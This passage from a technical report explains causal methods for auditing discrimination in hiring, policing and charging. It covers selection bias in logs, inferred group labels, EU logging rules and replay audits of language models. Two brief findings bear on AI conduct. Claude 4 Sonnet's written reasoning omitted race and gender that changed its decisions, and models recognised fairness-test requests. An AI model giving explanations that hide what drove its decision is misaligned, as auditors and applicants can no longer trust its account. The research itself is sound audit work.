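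In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three discovery methods on the Adult census data, the income benchmark discussed earlier. PC returned a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths. GES, which searches for the best-scoring diagram, also returned that arrow but no path from race to salary. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, returned a fully directed path to salary only from marital status and left sex, race and age unresolved.

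The example from Zanna and colleagues shows that "no path from race" may describe only one algorithm's output. They did not estimate any effects, and they do not claim that the three diagrams are equally credible. They propose that auditors record the alternative diagrams and important omissions on a "Causal Card", and accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding. FCI's result is probably the most useful of the three for an auditor, because FCI allows for hidden common causes, which are likely in income data.

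Agreement between methods can also mislead. LD3, PC and LDECC all produced an arrow from race to the COMPAS score, but all three used data that lacked the same 22 questionnaire answers. Rho and colleagues, using another discovery method on COMPAS data, chose a diagram with no causal path from race to the score. Running more algorithms on the public file would not resolve this disagreement, because the missing answers could account for the arrow.

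## Cases missing from the log and missing group labels

The COMPAS file lacked some of the variables used to compute each score. A log can also omit people, because it includes only those who reached the system, and group membership may have affected who reached it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,200 people from each group apply for a job. A filter screens their CVs, and a ranking model then decides who advances:

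| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong CVs that pass the filter | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Average CVs that pass the filter | 600 of 600 | 200 of 600 |
| Strong CVs in the log that advance | 80% | 70% |
| Average CVs in the log that advance | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone in the log who advances | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone who applied and advances | 60% | 40% |

The ranking model lowers group 1's chance of advancing by 10 percentage points, whether the CV is strong or average, but 60% of each group in its log advance. The filter had already removed two thirds of group 1's average CVs, so 75% of the group 1 applicants in the log have strong CVs, against 50% in group 0, which cancels the penalty in the overall rates. Across both stages, group 1's rate of advancing is 20 points lower than group 0's.

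### Police stops

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) describes this problem in police data. Officers record the people they stop but not the people they see and ignore. If they stop white civilians only for serious offences but stop minority civilians for minor ones as well, the recorded stops of white civilians are more dangerous on average. Officers may then use force equally often against both groups, even though they are quicker to use it against minorities in equally dangerous stops.

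Knox and colleagues write M for the first decision, the stop. Since M already stands for the certificate in this report, let S = 1 mean that a person got past the first stage and into the log. S is a mediator, but the log contains only cases where S = 1.

Some minority stops would have happened whatever the civilian's race. The rest, a share ρ, would not have happened to a white civilian in the same situation. Knox and colleagues assume that officers never stop someone only because they are white, so every white stop is of the first kind. If the two groups also met the police in comparable circumstances, the effect of race on force among minority stops is

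(minority rate − white rate) + ρ × white rate

The second term accounts for the share ρ of these stops in which officers would not have stopped a white civilian and so would have used no force. If officers use force in 20% of each group's stops and ρ is 0.3, the ordinary comparison gives an effect of zero, while the corrected effect is 6 percentage points.

Stop records contain almost no information about ρ, so the analyst has to take its value from other research. For New York City between 2003 and 2013, the estimated number of handcuffings of Black and Hispanic civilians due to racial bias is about 10,000 with the ordinary method and about 56,000 with the corrected method. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later revisited the values of ρ used for their main table. The New York figures are therefore better evidence of how much the estimates depend on ρ than of the exact number of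 people affected.

Knowing the total number of people the officers encountered from each of the two groups would make ρ unnecessary for estimating the effect over both stages. Knox and colleagues suggest getting these counts from traffic cameras or body-worn cameras. In hiring, the filter's log can supply them. Multiplying each group's 60% advancement rate by its pass rate (100% and 67%) gives 60% and 40%, which recovers the full 20-point gap.

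### The prosecutor's file

Gaebler and colleagues argue that much of this problem disappears if A means the suspect's race as the prosecutor perceives it. The arrest and the rest of the file then come before A, so holding them fixed blocks none of A's effect. The remaining danger is ordinary omitted-variable bias, from something the analyst cannot see that influenced the prosecutor.

They call their measure the second-stage sample average treatment effect:

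E[Y(1) − Y(0) given S = 1]

Here Y(a) is the charging decision the prosecutor would make if they perceived the suspect as belonging to group a. The average covers only people who were in fact arrested.

Two conditions identify it. "Subset ignorability" requires that, among people in the log whose files have the same other contents x, perceived group is unrelated to Y(0) and Y(1). The other condition is overlap at every x in the log. The effect then equals

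Σ_x P(x given S = 1) { E[Y given A=1, x, S=1] − E[Y given A=0, x, S=1] }

Since x contains mediators and confounders alike, this is the weighted controlled direct effect with conditional weights, computed among the people in the log.

In the hiring example, x is the strength of the CV. The difference is −10 points at both levels, so the average is also −10, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. More than a third of the variance comes from the 200 average CVs from group 1, which make up a tenth of the log. If the filter had rejected those as well, overlap would fail, and the auditor could estimate the effect only for strong CVs.

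The calculation fails if the log omits CV strength, because the auditor then gets a difference of zero again. But the log can omit anything that influenced only the filter without biasing the estimate for the ranking model. For example, if a recruiter also rejected some applicants after an awkward phone call, the log can leave out the call as long as the ranking model receives no information about it.

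### The simulation and the charging data

Gaebler and colleagues tested the argument on simulated arrests. The officers see whether a person is taking part in a drug deal, arrest Black people more readily, and write reports that are biased against them. The prosecutor knows only the report, the criminal record and the suspect's race. The researchers simulated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 encounters for each of 25 combinations of discrimination in arrests and in charging.

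When the data included the officer's report, the estimates matched the true effect of race on charging no matter how biased the arrests were. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time. Without the report, the analysis underestimated discrimination in every combination, and the intervals contained the true effect only 1% to 30% of the time.

Under the published settings, when race raises the chance of a charge by 20 points, leaving out the report lowers the estimate by about 2 points. This error arises because the simulated officers take race into account when making arrests. If they didn't, the error would be only about 0.4 points, in the other direction. The selection bias that Knox and colleagues describe is therefore present in this simulation too, but it affects the estimate only when part of the file is missing.

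Gaebler and colleagues then studied felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They describe the data as covering about 20,000 arrests, but the samples they analyse are larger, with 25,918 in the race analysis and 34,871 in the gender analysis.

| Comparison | Share charged | Difference after adjustment, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 51% and 45% | +2.5 (1.4 to 3.7) |
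| Black and white suspects | 51% and 50% | −0.8 (−1.8 to 0.2) |

The adjusted figures come from a linear regression with no interactions between race or gender and the other variables, so opposite effects in different kinds of case could partly cancel. The data also lack some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence. In a sensitivity analysis, a hidden factor with as much explanatory power as criminal history could not change the sign of either estimate. A hidden factor as strong as the alleged offences or the district could easily reverse the sign for race, and would come close to reversing it for gender. One as strong as everything in the data except the alleged offences could bring the race effect above 13 points.

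They conclude that perceived race and gender had limited effects on charging in this county. That conclusion could be wrong if the missing evidence differed enough between groups. Forensic evidence can decide a case, so it might matter more than criminal history.

Even a correct estimate would cover only the prosecutors' decisions and leave out discrimination in who gets arrested, how officers write reports, and how people acquired criminal records. For example, prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at nearly identical rates in 1,637 drug possession cases, but 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents.

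### How far the two sides disagree

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied to an earlier version of the argument. They call subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition that holds only when omitted-variable bias and selection bias cancel exactly. But they also say it holds without that coincidence if the first stage does not discriminate or if no unlogged factor influences both stages. They consider both circumstances implausible for police use of force, because the officer who decides to stop someone brings the same suspicion or mood to the decision to use force.

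In their 2022 version, Gaebler and colleagues accept that use of force is a difficult case. When one officer makes both decisions, it is hard to imagine changing the civilian's race between them. The two sides therefore disagree less about prosecutors than about police. A ranking model resembles the prosecutor, since a log can in principle store all of the model's inputs.

Knox and colleagues also conclude that selection makes analysts underestimate discrimination. The note *Bias both ways* traces this conclusion to the assumption that force is at least as likely in stops that would happen whatever the civilian's race as in stops that happen only because the civilian is a minority. In the note's counterexample, one type of officer stops many people and seldom uses force, while another stops few people but uses force against most of the minority civilians they stop. Force follows 300 of 800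 minority stops and 60 of 600 other stops, a difference of 27.5 points. The true effect of race once a stop has happened is 25 points, so the comparison overestimates discrimination.

The direction of the error depends on whom the first stage lets through. In the hiring example, group 1 applicants with strong CVs pass as often as their group 0 counterparts, but those with average CVs pass only a third as often. The group 1 applicants in the log therefore have better CVs on average than the group 0 applicants, and an auditor who can't see CV strength underestimates the penalty. If the first stage instead held back group 1 applicants with strong CVs, the same auditor would overestimate the penalty.

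### An advertisement, a filter and a ranking model

Many employers recruit through targeted advertisements, so selection can begin before anyone applies. Suppose 2,000 people in group 0 and 4,000 in group 1 are qualified for the job, but the advertising platform shows the advertisement to a larger share of group 0. The result is the 1,200 applicants from each group. The share who advance then depends on where the auditor starts counting:

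| Starting point | Group 0 advance | Group 1 advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the filter | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| At application | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Before the advertisement | 36% | 12% | 0.33 |

An employer that calculates the impact ratio from the ranking model's log would get a ratio of 1 and pass the four-fifths rule, but it would fail if it calculated the ratio from all applications.

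Gaebler and colleagues argue that no starting point is statistically preferable to the others. The combined effect of the filter and the ranking model is a total effect if the process begins with the application, but a second-stage effect if it begins with the advertisement. The auditor should choose the starting point according to whose conduct is in question, and make sure that the groups are comparable at that point once the logged variables are held fixed.

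An audit of the ranking model alone needs a log of every input the model reads, including any score the filter passes on. Such an audit is right to hold that score fixed, but it then won't count it as discrimination if the filter lowers group 1's scores. The filter therefore needs its own audit, which requires the rejected applications, and these may be the first records the employer deletes.

Software shared by both stages can also introduce an unlogged common cause. Suppose one vendor supplies the filter and the ranking model, and both convert the full CV text into the same numerical summary. If the log stores only the job titles and certificates extracted from the CV, the summary is an unlogged influence on both decisions, like the officer's suspicion. Logging the full text or the summary would solve this.

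The advertisement is the hardest stage to audit because the employer has no record of people who never saw it. The platform may have logged who saw it, but the auditor also needs to know how many qualified people in each group could have seen it. Employment statistics can give a rough count by occupation and area.

### When the log does not record group

Many logs don't record the protected attribute, so auditors often infer it. One common method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, combines a person's surname and address. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1, and a neighbourhood is home to 2% of everyone in group 1 and 0.5% of everyone in group 0. The odds that a person with that surname and address belongs to group 1 are 0.3 × 2 to 0.7 × 0.5, which is a probability of 63%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are independent within each group.

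American regulators have used this method for non-mortgage loans, where lenders generally may not ask about race. Gaebler and colleagues used surnames to correct existing labels, because the county they studied had apparently recorded both Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people as white.

Label errors unrelated to decisions make a direct effect look smaller. If 90% of the people labelled group 1 belong to it, and so do 10% of the people labelled group 0, a 10-point penalty appears as 8 points. But the shrinkage can differ between cells. In the main hiring example, where cell effects of −20 and +20 points make both controlled direct effects zero, suppose the labels preserve 80% of each effect in the north and 40% in the south. CDE(0) then appears to be +4 points and CDE(1) appears to be −4.

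Group-label errors related to a mediator also distort the split between direct and mediated effects. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 hold the certificate. The model advances 70% of certified and 50% of uncertified applicants from group 0, and 10 percentage points fewer of each from group 1. Half of group 1's certificate holders live in mixed neighbourhoods, so the auditor's method mislabels them as group 0. All other labels are correct.

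| | Correct labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a certificate (group 0 / group 1) | 80% / 40% | 83% / 25% |
| Gap in advancement | −18 points | −20 points |
| Natural direct effect | −10 points | −8.3 points |
| Effect through the certificate | −8 points | −11.7 points |

The inferred labels put some certified group 1 applicants in group 0, so group 1 appears to have fewer certificates than it does. As a result, certificates seem to explain 58% of the gap, when the correct figure is 44%. A larger log would not fix this, because the same kinds of people would still be mislabeled.

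Inferring group from address causes another problem if the model also uses address as an input. If the auditor infers group from postcode alone, everyone in a postcode gets the same label, so the auditor cannot compare groups within a postcode. An auditor who compares groups across postcodes instead would mistake an effect of postcode for a direct effect of group. Adding surnames gives the labels some variation within postcodes, but the estimate then depends heavily on how well surnames identify group.

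#### Bounds and linked data

The auditor can calculate the range of results that the group probabilities allow, without assigning a label to each applicant. For example, suppose 200 applicants share the same certificate status and region, with 100 in each of two sets of surnames. In the first set, 95% belong to group 1 and 40 people advance. In the second, 5% belong to group 1 and 60 people advance. Between 35 and 45 of the 100 group 1 applicants must then have advanced, as must between 55 and 65 of the 100 group 0 applicants. The difference is between −30 and −10 percentage points, so group 1 does worse in this cell.

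If the surnames are less informative, with 60% and 40% in group 1, the same decisions are consistent with anything from −100 to +60 points. Such bounds are therefore useful mainly where names or addresses identify a person's group almost perfectly. The calculation also treats the percentages as exact for these applicants, but national surname figures may be wrong for the people who apply to one employer.

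Linking the log to a source of group labels can narrow the range. Some US states record race on their voter rolls, and an employer can ask a random sample of applicants to state their group. The auditor can use the matched cases to measure how often the inferred labels are wrong for each combination of certificate, region and decision, and then correct the full log. But the matched cases are themselves a selected group. If rejected applicants rarely answer the survey, the error rates among those who do may not apply to the rest.

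Whether an inferred label is an error depends on what A means. The name matters more than how the applicant identifies if the auditor is testing how the model responds to a name that suggests group 1, but the auditor needs applicants' actual group to test whether members of group 1 are harmed.

### European rules on logs and sensitive data

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring once the system is in use. An auditor can use these purposes to argue for logging model versions and inputs, though not necessarily an applicant's group.

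According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law overrides that minimum. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

The December 2027 start date for recruitment tools also applies to credit scoring and the other high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

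The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Commission had proposed to allow processing wherever it was "necessary", but legislators kept the test of "strictly necessary".

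Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out several of the safeguards in the new Article 4a. An organisation may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and it must restrict re-use, secure the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. An employer who wants to collect applicants' ethnicity would therefore have to explain why the audit cannot work without it. One possible reason is the distortion from inferred labels. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the rule, since the EU's Court of Justice has treated data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait as sensitive.

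The deletion rule makes later checks harder, because a second auditor may find the decisions but not the group labels. If no cell is small enough to identify someone, an employer could reduce this problem by keeping anonymous counts of applicants and decisions for each group in each cell. Those counts are enough to recompute every average of the cell effects.

### Fixing the diagram in advance

An auditor with a complete log can still choose a causal diagram after seeing the results. In the census income data, changing the lists of mediators and confounders reduced the estimated direct effect from 16 points to about zero. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* proposes that an institution publish its diagram before deployment and mark each path as allowed or forbidden.

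Each decision then produces a signed packet containing the inputs, the decision, the contribution of each path, and a digital fingerprint of the diagram. The system groups the packets' fingerprints into a tree, signs the top of the tree, and links it to the top of the previous tree. Changing an old packet would change its fingerprint and break the chain. An auditor can check one packet without downloading the whole log. The prototype produced about 4,100 packets a second.

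The accompanying measure, the causal harm rate, is the share of people whose decision would change if the protected attribute changed only along forbidden paths. It counts changes in either direction, so opposite effects on different people can't cancel out.

The main test used 10,000 synthetic loan applicants based on Palestinian banking statistics. When the data included direct discrimination against women, the harm rate was 0.43. When the committed diagram left out the direct arrow from gender to the decision, the rate fell to 0.012, the same as in the data without discrimination. A further test gave a rate of 0.386 for discrimination through age, which is hard to interpret because gender has no effect on age in the published equations.

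Signed packets can therefore prove which diagram the institution chose and that nobody has altered the records since, but a diagram with a missing arrow will pass the same checks. The design also assumes that the institution creates the packets honestly. If it creates them only for applicants who pass the filter, a tamper-evident log can still omit the 400 average CVs from group 1.

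## Re-running the model on logged cases

A log shows how the model treated each applicant as a member of one group. An auditor who can query the model can also run a replay audit to see how it treats the same application when the group is switched. The auditor changes the protected attribute or a signal of it in a logged case, keeps every other input the same, and runs the deployed model again.

For an applicant with certificate status m in region c, re-running the model gives f(1,m,c) − f(0,m,c), where f is the model's probability of advancing the application and the first argument is the applicant's group. This difference is the direct effect of group on the model's output for that case, and computing it requires no assumption about unlogged causes of the decision. Estimating the effect from logs alone requires the assumption, given in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, that group and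 certificate status are as good as randomised among similar applicants. When the model is re-run, this assumption holds for its output because the auditor sets both fields.

In the earlier example with unlogged experience, the log analysis gave a direct effect of +13.4 points for a model that ignores group. A replay changes only the group field and keeps the applicant's experience in the file, so the decision stays the same and the effect is zero for everyone. The auditor doesn't need to know that experience matters, but the stored file has to be complete. An auditor who has only group, certificate and region would have no value to enter for experience.

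*Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (2020) proves that an audit from logs is also sound if the auditor knows all the direct causes of the decision and conditions on them. But when a model has many inputs, few applicants have a match in the other group. Re-running the model on an applicant's logged case with only the protected attribute changed creates that match.

### What the average over the log measures

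In the main hiring example, a log of 1,000 applicants contains 800 in cells where the direct effect is −20 points and 200 in cells where it is +20. The average over the log is therefore (800 × (−20) + 200 × 20)/1,000 = −12 points, or −0.12. In general, for n logged applicants with certificate status M_i and region C_i,

(1/n) Σ_i [f(1, M_i, C_i) − f(0, M_i, C_i)] = Σ_m Σ_c P(m,c) d(m,c)

Each applicant keeps their own certificate status and region, so the replay average weights each combination of the two by its joint share P(m,c). The average is therefore Hoshino's conditionally weighted controlled direct effect.

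To get the marginal version, which is 0 in this example, the auditor has to shuffle certificates among applicants before running the files, so that certificate status no longer depends on region. Setting every certificate field to 1 gives CDE(1), also 0.

A replay also avoids the cross-world assumption for group 0 applicants. Their logged certificate status is the one they have as members of group 0, so changing only the group field gives Y(1, M(0)). Averaging the resulting change in output over group 0's files gives the natural direct effect for group 0, which is −12 here. Extending this figure to all applicants also requires assuming that group 1 would have had the same mix of certificates and regions as group 0 if its members had belonged to group 0.

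### When the model has no group field

If the model does not take group as an input, changing the group field has no effect. The auditor must then decide which inputs signal group and whether to change them or hold them fixed.

Suppose a model reads the applicant's name, postcode and certificate. A name typical of group 1 lowers the chance of advancing by 2 percentage points, and an eastern postcode lowers it by 15. In group 1, 70% of applicants live in the east, compared with 20% in group 0. The employer has set a limit of 5 points for any effect of group:

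| What the auditor changes | What stays fixed | Effect, in points | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group field in the log | Name, postcode, certificate | 0 | Yes |
| Name | Postcode, certificate | −2 | Yes |
| Name and postcode | Certificate | −9.5 | No |

For the last row, the auditor runs each file twice, first with a name and postcode drawn from group 0's applicants and then with a name and postcode drawn from group 1's. The share of eastern postcodes is 50 percentage points higher in the second run, which accounts for a drop of 7.5 points. The change of name accounts for a further drop of 2 points.

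*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) offers a way to choose which inputs to change and which to hold fixed. It calls a home address a proxy variable because an employer typically cannot justify treating applicants differently based on it. A record of community service is an explaining variable if it shows that someone suits the job. By this standard, the auditor should change the postcode and hold a job-related certificate fixed. The law may also treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination, so the auditor should decide which inputs to change before seeing any results.

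Such a list is hard to complete when the input is free text. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues studied 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals, a simple classifier could still predict race and gender from what remained, and the selection ratios from GPT-3.5's ratings barely changed. They point out that a name-swap test would correctly find no effect in a model that deletes names before rating, but would give only "limited assurances".

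In their own experiment, they changed names, titles and pronouns. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen without regard to race or gender, so their estimate excludes any effect of the real college. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the college signal by adding membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés. The network belonged to either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta as the employer, the language models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges.

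College also signals prestige and location, so this result alone does not show that the models responded to race. Karvonen and Marks found better evidence inside the open models. They used a separate dataset to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from white people, and neutralising that pattern greatly reduced the effect of college. An auditor who can only submit queries could not run this test.

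### Audits that swap names

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) replayed about 1.1 million first messages from ChatGPT users, generating new replies as if the user had a different name. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the study could change the name without editing the message. A second language model then judged whether each pair of replies matched a harmful stereotype.

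The replies vary from run to run, which can look like bias. If a request for project ideas produces engineering or education projects equally often for any name, the man will get engineering and the woman education in a quarter of paired replies, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotypical ones. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random chats, but GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on requests to write a story. Subtraction would also cancel real effects that run in opposite directions on different requests, although Eloundou and colleagues rarely found requests where the stereotype was reversed.

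Later hiring studies have mostly found that recent models slightly favour women and minority applicants. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the teaching study, found this pattern and suggests that it comes from training meant to remove bias. In its supplement, which covers 11 models, the rating differences amount to a few percentage points in hiring rates.

The gap can depend heavily on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks told models to avoid bias and tested them on about 110 real résumés. With a simple prompt, four open models showed racial gaps below 2 percentage points. Adding the company's name, its location and a description of its culture raised the largest gap to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models were told to reason first,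 and returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who replays applications without the employer's full prompt could measure the wrong effect, so the log needs to store the prompt too.

Stored explanations are a poor substitute for re-running the model, because they can omit an attribute that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never acknowledged race or gender.

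The wording of the job advertisement can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording for six open models. "Agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered female candidates' scores, while communal language partly reversed the penalty. The experiments attached explicit demographic labels to candidates, and a further test identified those labels as the main cause, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of studies that only swap names. If an employer uses both kinds of advertisement, direct effects could cancel in the overall average, so the auditor should also average the replay results separately for each kind.

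#### Counting changed decisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, advanced candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding ones by 3.01 points.

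Many more decisions changed than these gaps suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced only the white-sounding candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443, a difference in 5.8% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Given its 3.01-point gap, about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and about 1,460 the white-sounding one. Some of the differences may come from particular names or random variation. Separating these from the effect of race would take several names and repeated runs for each candidate.

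Barach's August 2026 hiring audit mainly reports changed decisions. The method sets the protected attributes to an advantaged baseline, scores each case again and flags it if the decision changes. On the Adult census data, it flagged 8.0% of decisions. Rejections that would have become acceptances made up 0.9% of all decisions. The other 7.1% must be acceptances that would have become rejections, so nearly nine in ten flagged people had benefited from their protected attributes.

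That is odd if the baseline is the higher-earning group on every attribute, as Barach describes, because moving people to it should seldom lower their scores. Men's scores also averaged 7.49 points above their own baseline scores. Age could explain both results, since Barach codes people over 40 as disadvantaged although they tend to earn more in the census data. An auditor using this method should change one attribute at a time and report whether each change raises or lowers the score.

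Barach audited logistic regressions trained for the study, so the percentages do not describe any employer's system. The more informative result is that reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.08 to 0.45, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes.

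#### How the request affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the data rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four, but the study could have missed penalties of up to 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage.

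When a request listed the same application under four names, the models always ranked all four equal. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When asked an open question about the purpose of such requests, the models described a fairness test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. Being listed first also raised an application by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic signal.

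Replaying logged cases avoids some of these problems because the applications are real and the model receives only one version of each at a time. If the deployed model ranks applicants in batches, the auditor should resubmit each logged batch in its original order with one application changed.

### What can go wrong in a replay

Changing an application can make it inconsistent, for example by pairing a man's name with membership of a women's rowing team. To avoid such contradictions, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues removed references to spouses, parenthood and ethnic background, but the model then rates a file that no employer received. To check whether the removals matter, an auditor can run the shortened file under the original name and compare the result with the logged decision. Other changes produce consistent but unusual files, and a model may respond erratically to combinations that were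 rare in its training data. Such responses are real, but they are weak evidence of how the model treated the people who applied.

Names also signal social class, age and immigrant background. The teaching study used 20 names for each combination of race and gender, drawn from North Carolina's voter file, and found that individual names made little difference beyond the group they signalled. Most of a group's names could still share a class association, though. The names were also the ones that most strongly signalled each group, so the effect may be smaller for applicants with less distinctive names.

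Randomness in a model's outputs adds noise to the estimated effect. In preliminary tests for the teaching study, ratings of the same application varied by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not make it fully deterministic. Suppose the model in the hiring example decides each application by a random draw at the rate stated for its cell. Running both versions of 1,000 applications once gives an average effect with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, and running each version 20 times reduces it to about 0.5. To make a claim about one applicant, the auditor also has to run the unchanged file repeatedly, since the decision might have changed even without the edit.

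The version that made the logged decisions may no longer be available. An auditor who re-ran GPT-3.5 Turbo's logged cases on GPT-5.4 mini would probably find no racial gap, because Gao and colleagues found none in the newer model. Employers could avoid losing access to old versions by requiring vendors to keep them available for as long as applicants can bring claims. If the version is gone, the log is the only evidence of how it behaved.

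A conversation is also hard to replay. If changing the applicant's name changes an interview chatbot's first question, the applicant's logged answer may not fit the new question. For this reason, Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each chat.

### Human review after the model

A replay tests only the model's output, but a recruiter often makes the final decision. Suppose the model advances half of each group, and the replay finds no effect of group on any application. The recruiter then interviews 80% of the advanced applicants from group 0 and 60% of those from group 1. As a result, 40% of all applicants in group 0 get interviews, compared with 30% in group 1. The replay cannot detect this 10-point gap because it comes from the recruiter's decisions.

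The recruiter can also reduce or remove an effect of the model, for instance by interviewing applicants whom it wrongly rejected. Vecchione and colleagues warn that a hiring manager who receives a "fair" shortlist may move the bias to a later stage. They cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies measured job offers, and they showed substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

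The auditor cannot rerun the recruiter's original decision, because the recruiter remembers the applicant and may have learned things that never entered the file. The auditor can compare the recruiter's decisions on applicants with the same model score and the same logged information, but this again assumes that no unlogged cause distorts the comparison. A new experiment could give recruiters fictitious files with different names, which would show how they respond now but not how they decided the logged cases.

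### Why the mediated effect needs more than queries

Querying the model cannot show how group affects who holds a certificate, because the model's outputs would be the same whatever caused the difference in certificate rates. In the hiring example, the −4 points that the earlier analysis attributed to certificates are a mediated effect only if group membership caused the whole difference. If family background influenced both group and access to courses, and group had no effect on certificates, the mediated effect would be zero and the −4 points would be spurious.

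A replay that changes the certificate along with the group field has the same limitation. The auditor has to choose a certificate status for the changed application, because the log does not show which status the applicant would have had as a member of the other group. Drawing the status from the other group's applicants in the same region is reasonable only if the two groups there do not differ for other reasons. Similarly, the 9.5-point effect of name and postcode measures how the model responds to the two groups' typical names and addresses, but treating it as an effect of group requires assuming that group membership explains why the addresses differ.

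### Combining the replay with the log

An auditor with both kinds of access can use the replay for the model's part of the process and the log for the rest:

1. **Set the terms.** Before running anything, list the inputs that signal group, state which of them to change and which to hold fixed, and choose the weights.
2. **Reproduce the logged decisions.** Run a random sample of unchanged files through the logged model version with the original prompt. If the results differ from the log by more than random variation would explain, the replay describes the current system and may not apply to past decisions.
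3. **Run the changed files.** Submit each version separately, or in its original batch, with several names per group and repeated runs.
4. **Average the differences.** Report the average over the log, the result for each combination of certificate and region, and the number of decisions that changed in each direction.
5. **Estimate what happened outside the model.** Use the log, and outside data if available, to estimate how certificates differ by group within each region, how the recruiter treated similar applicants, and whom any earlier filter removed. State the assumptions behind each estimate.
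6. **Compare the two direct effects.** Estimate the model's direct effect from the log alone, with the same weights as the replay.

The last step can expose a fault in the log analysis. In the experience example, the disagreement between the two estimates would show the auditor that the log analysis had left out something the model uses. Adding experience to the analysis would bring the two estimates together and would also correct the estimate of the effect through the certificate, which the auditor cannot check directly by replay.
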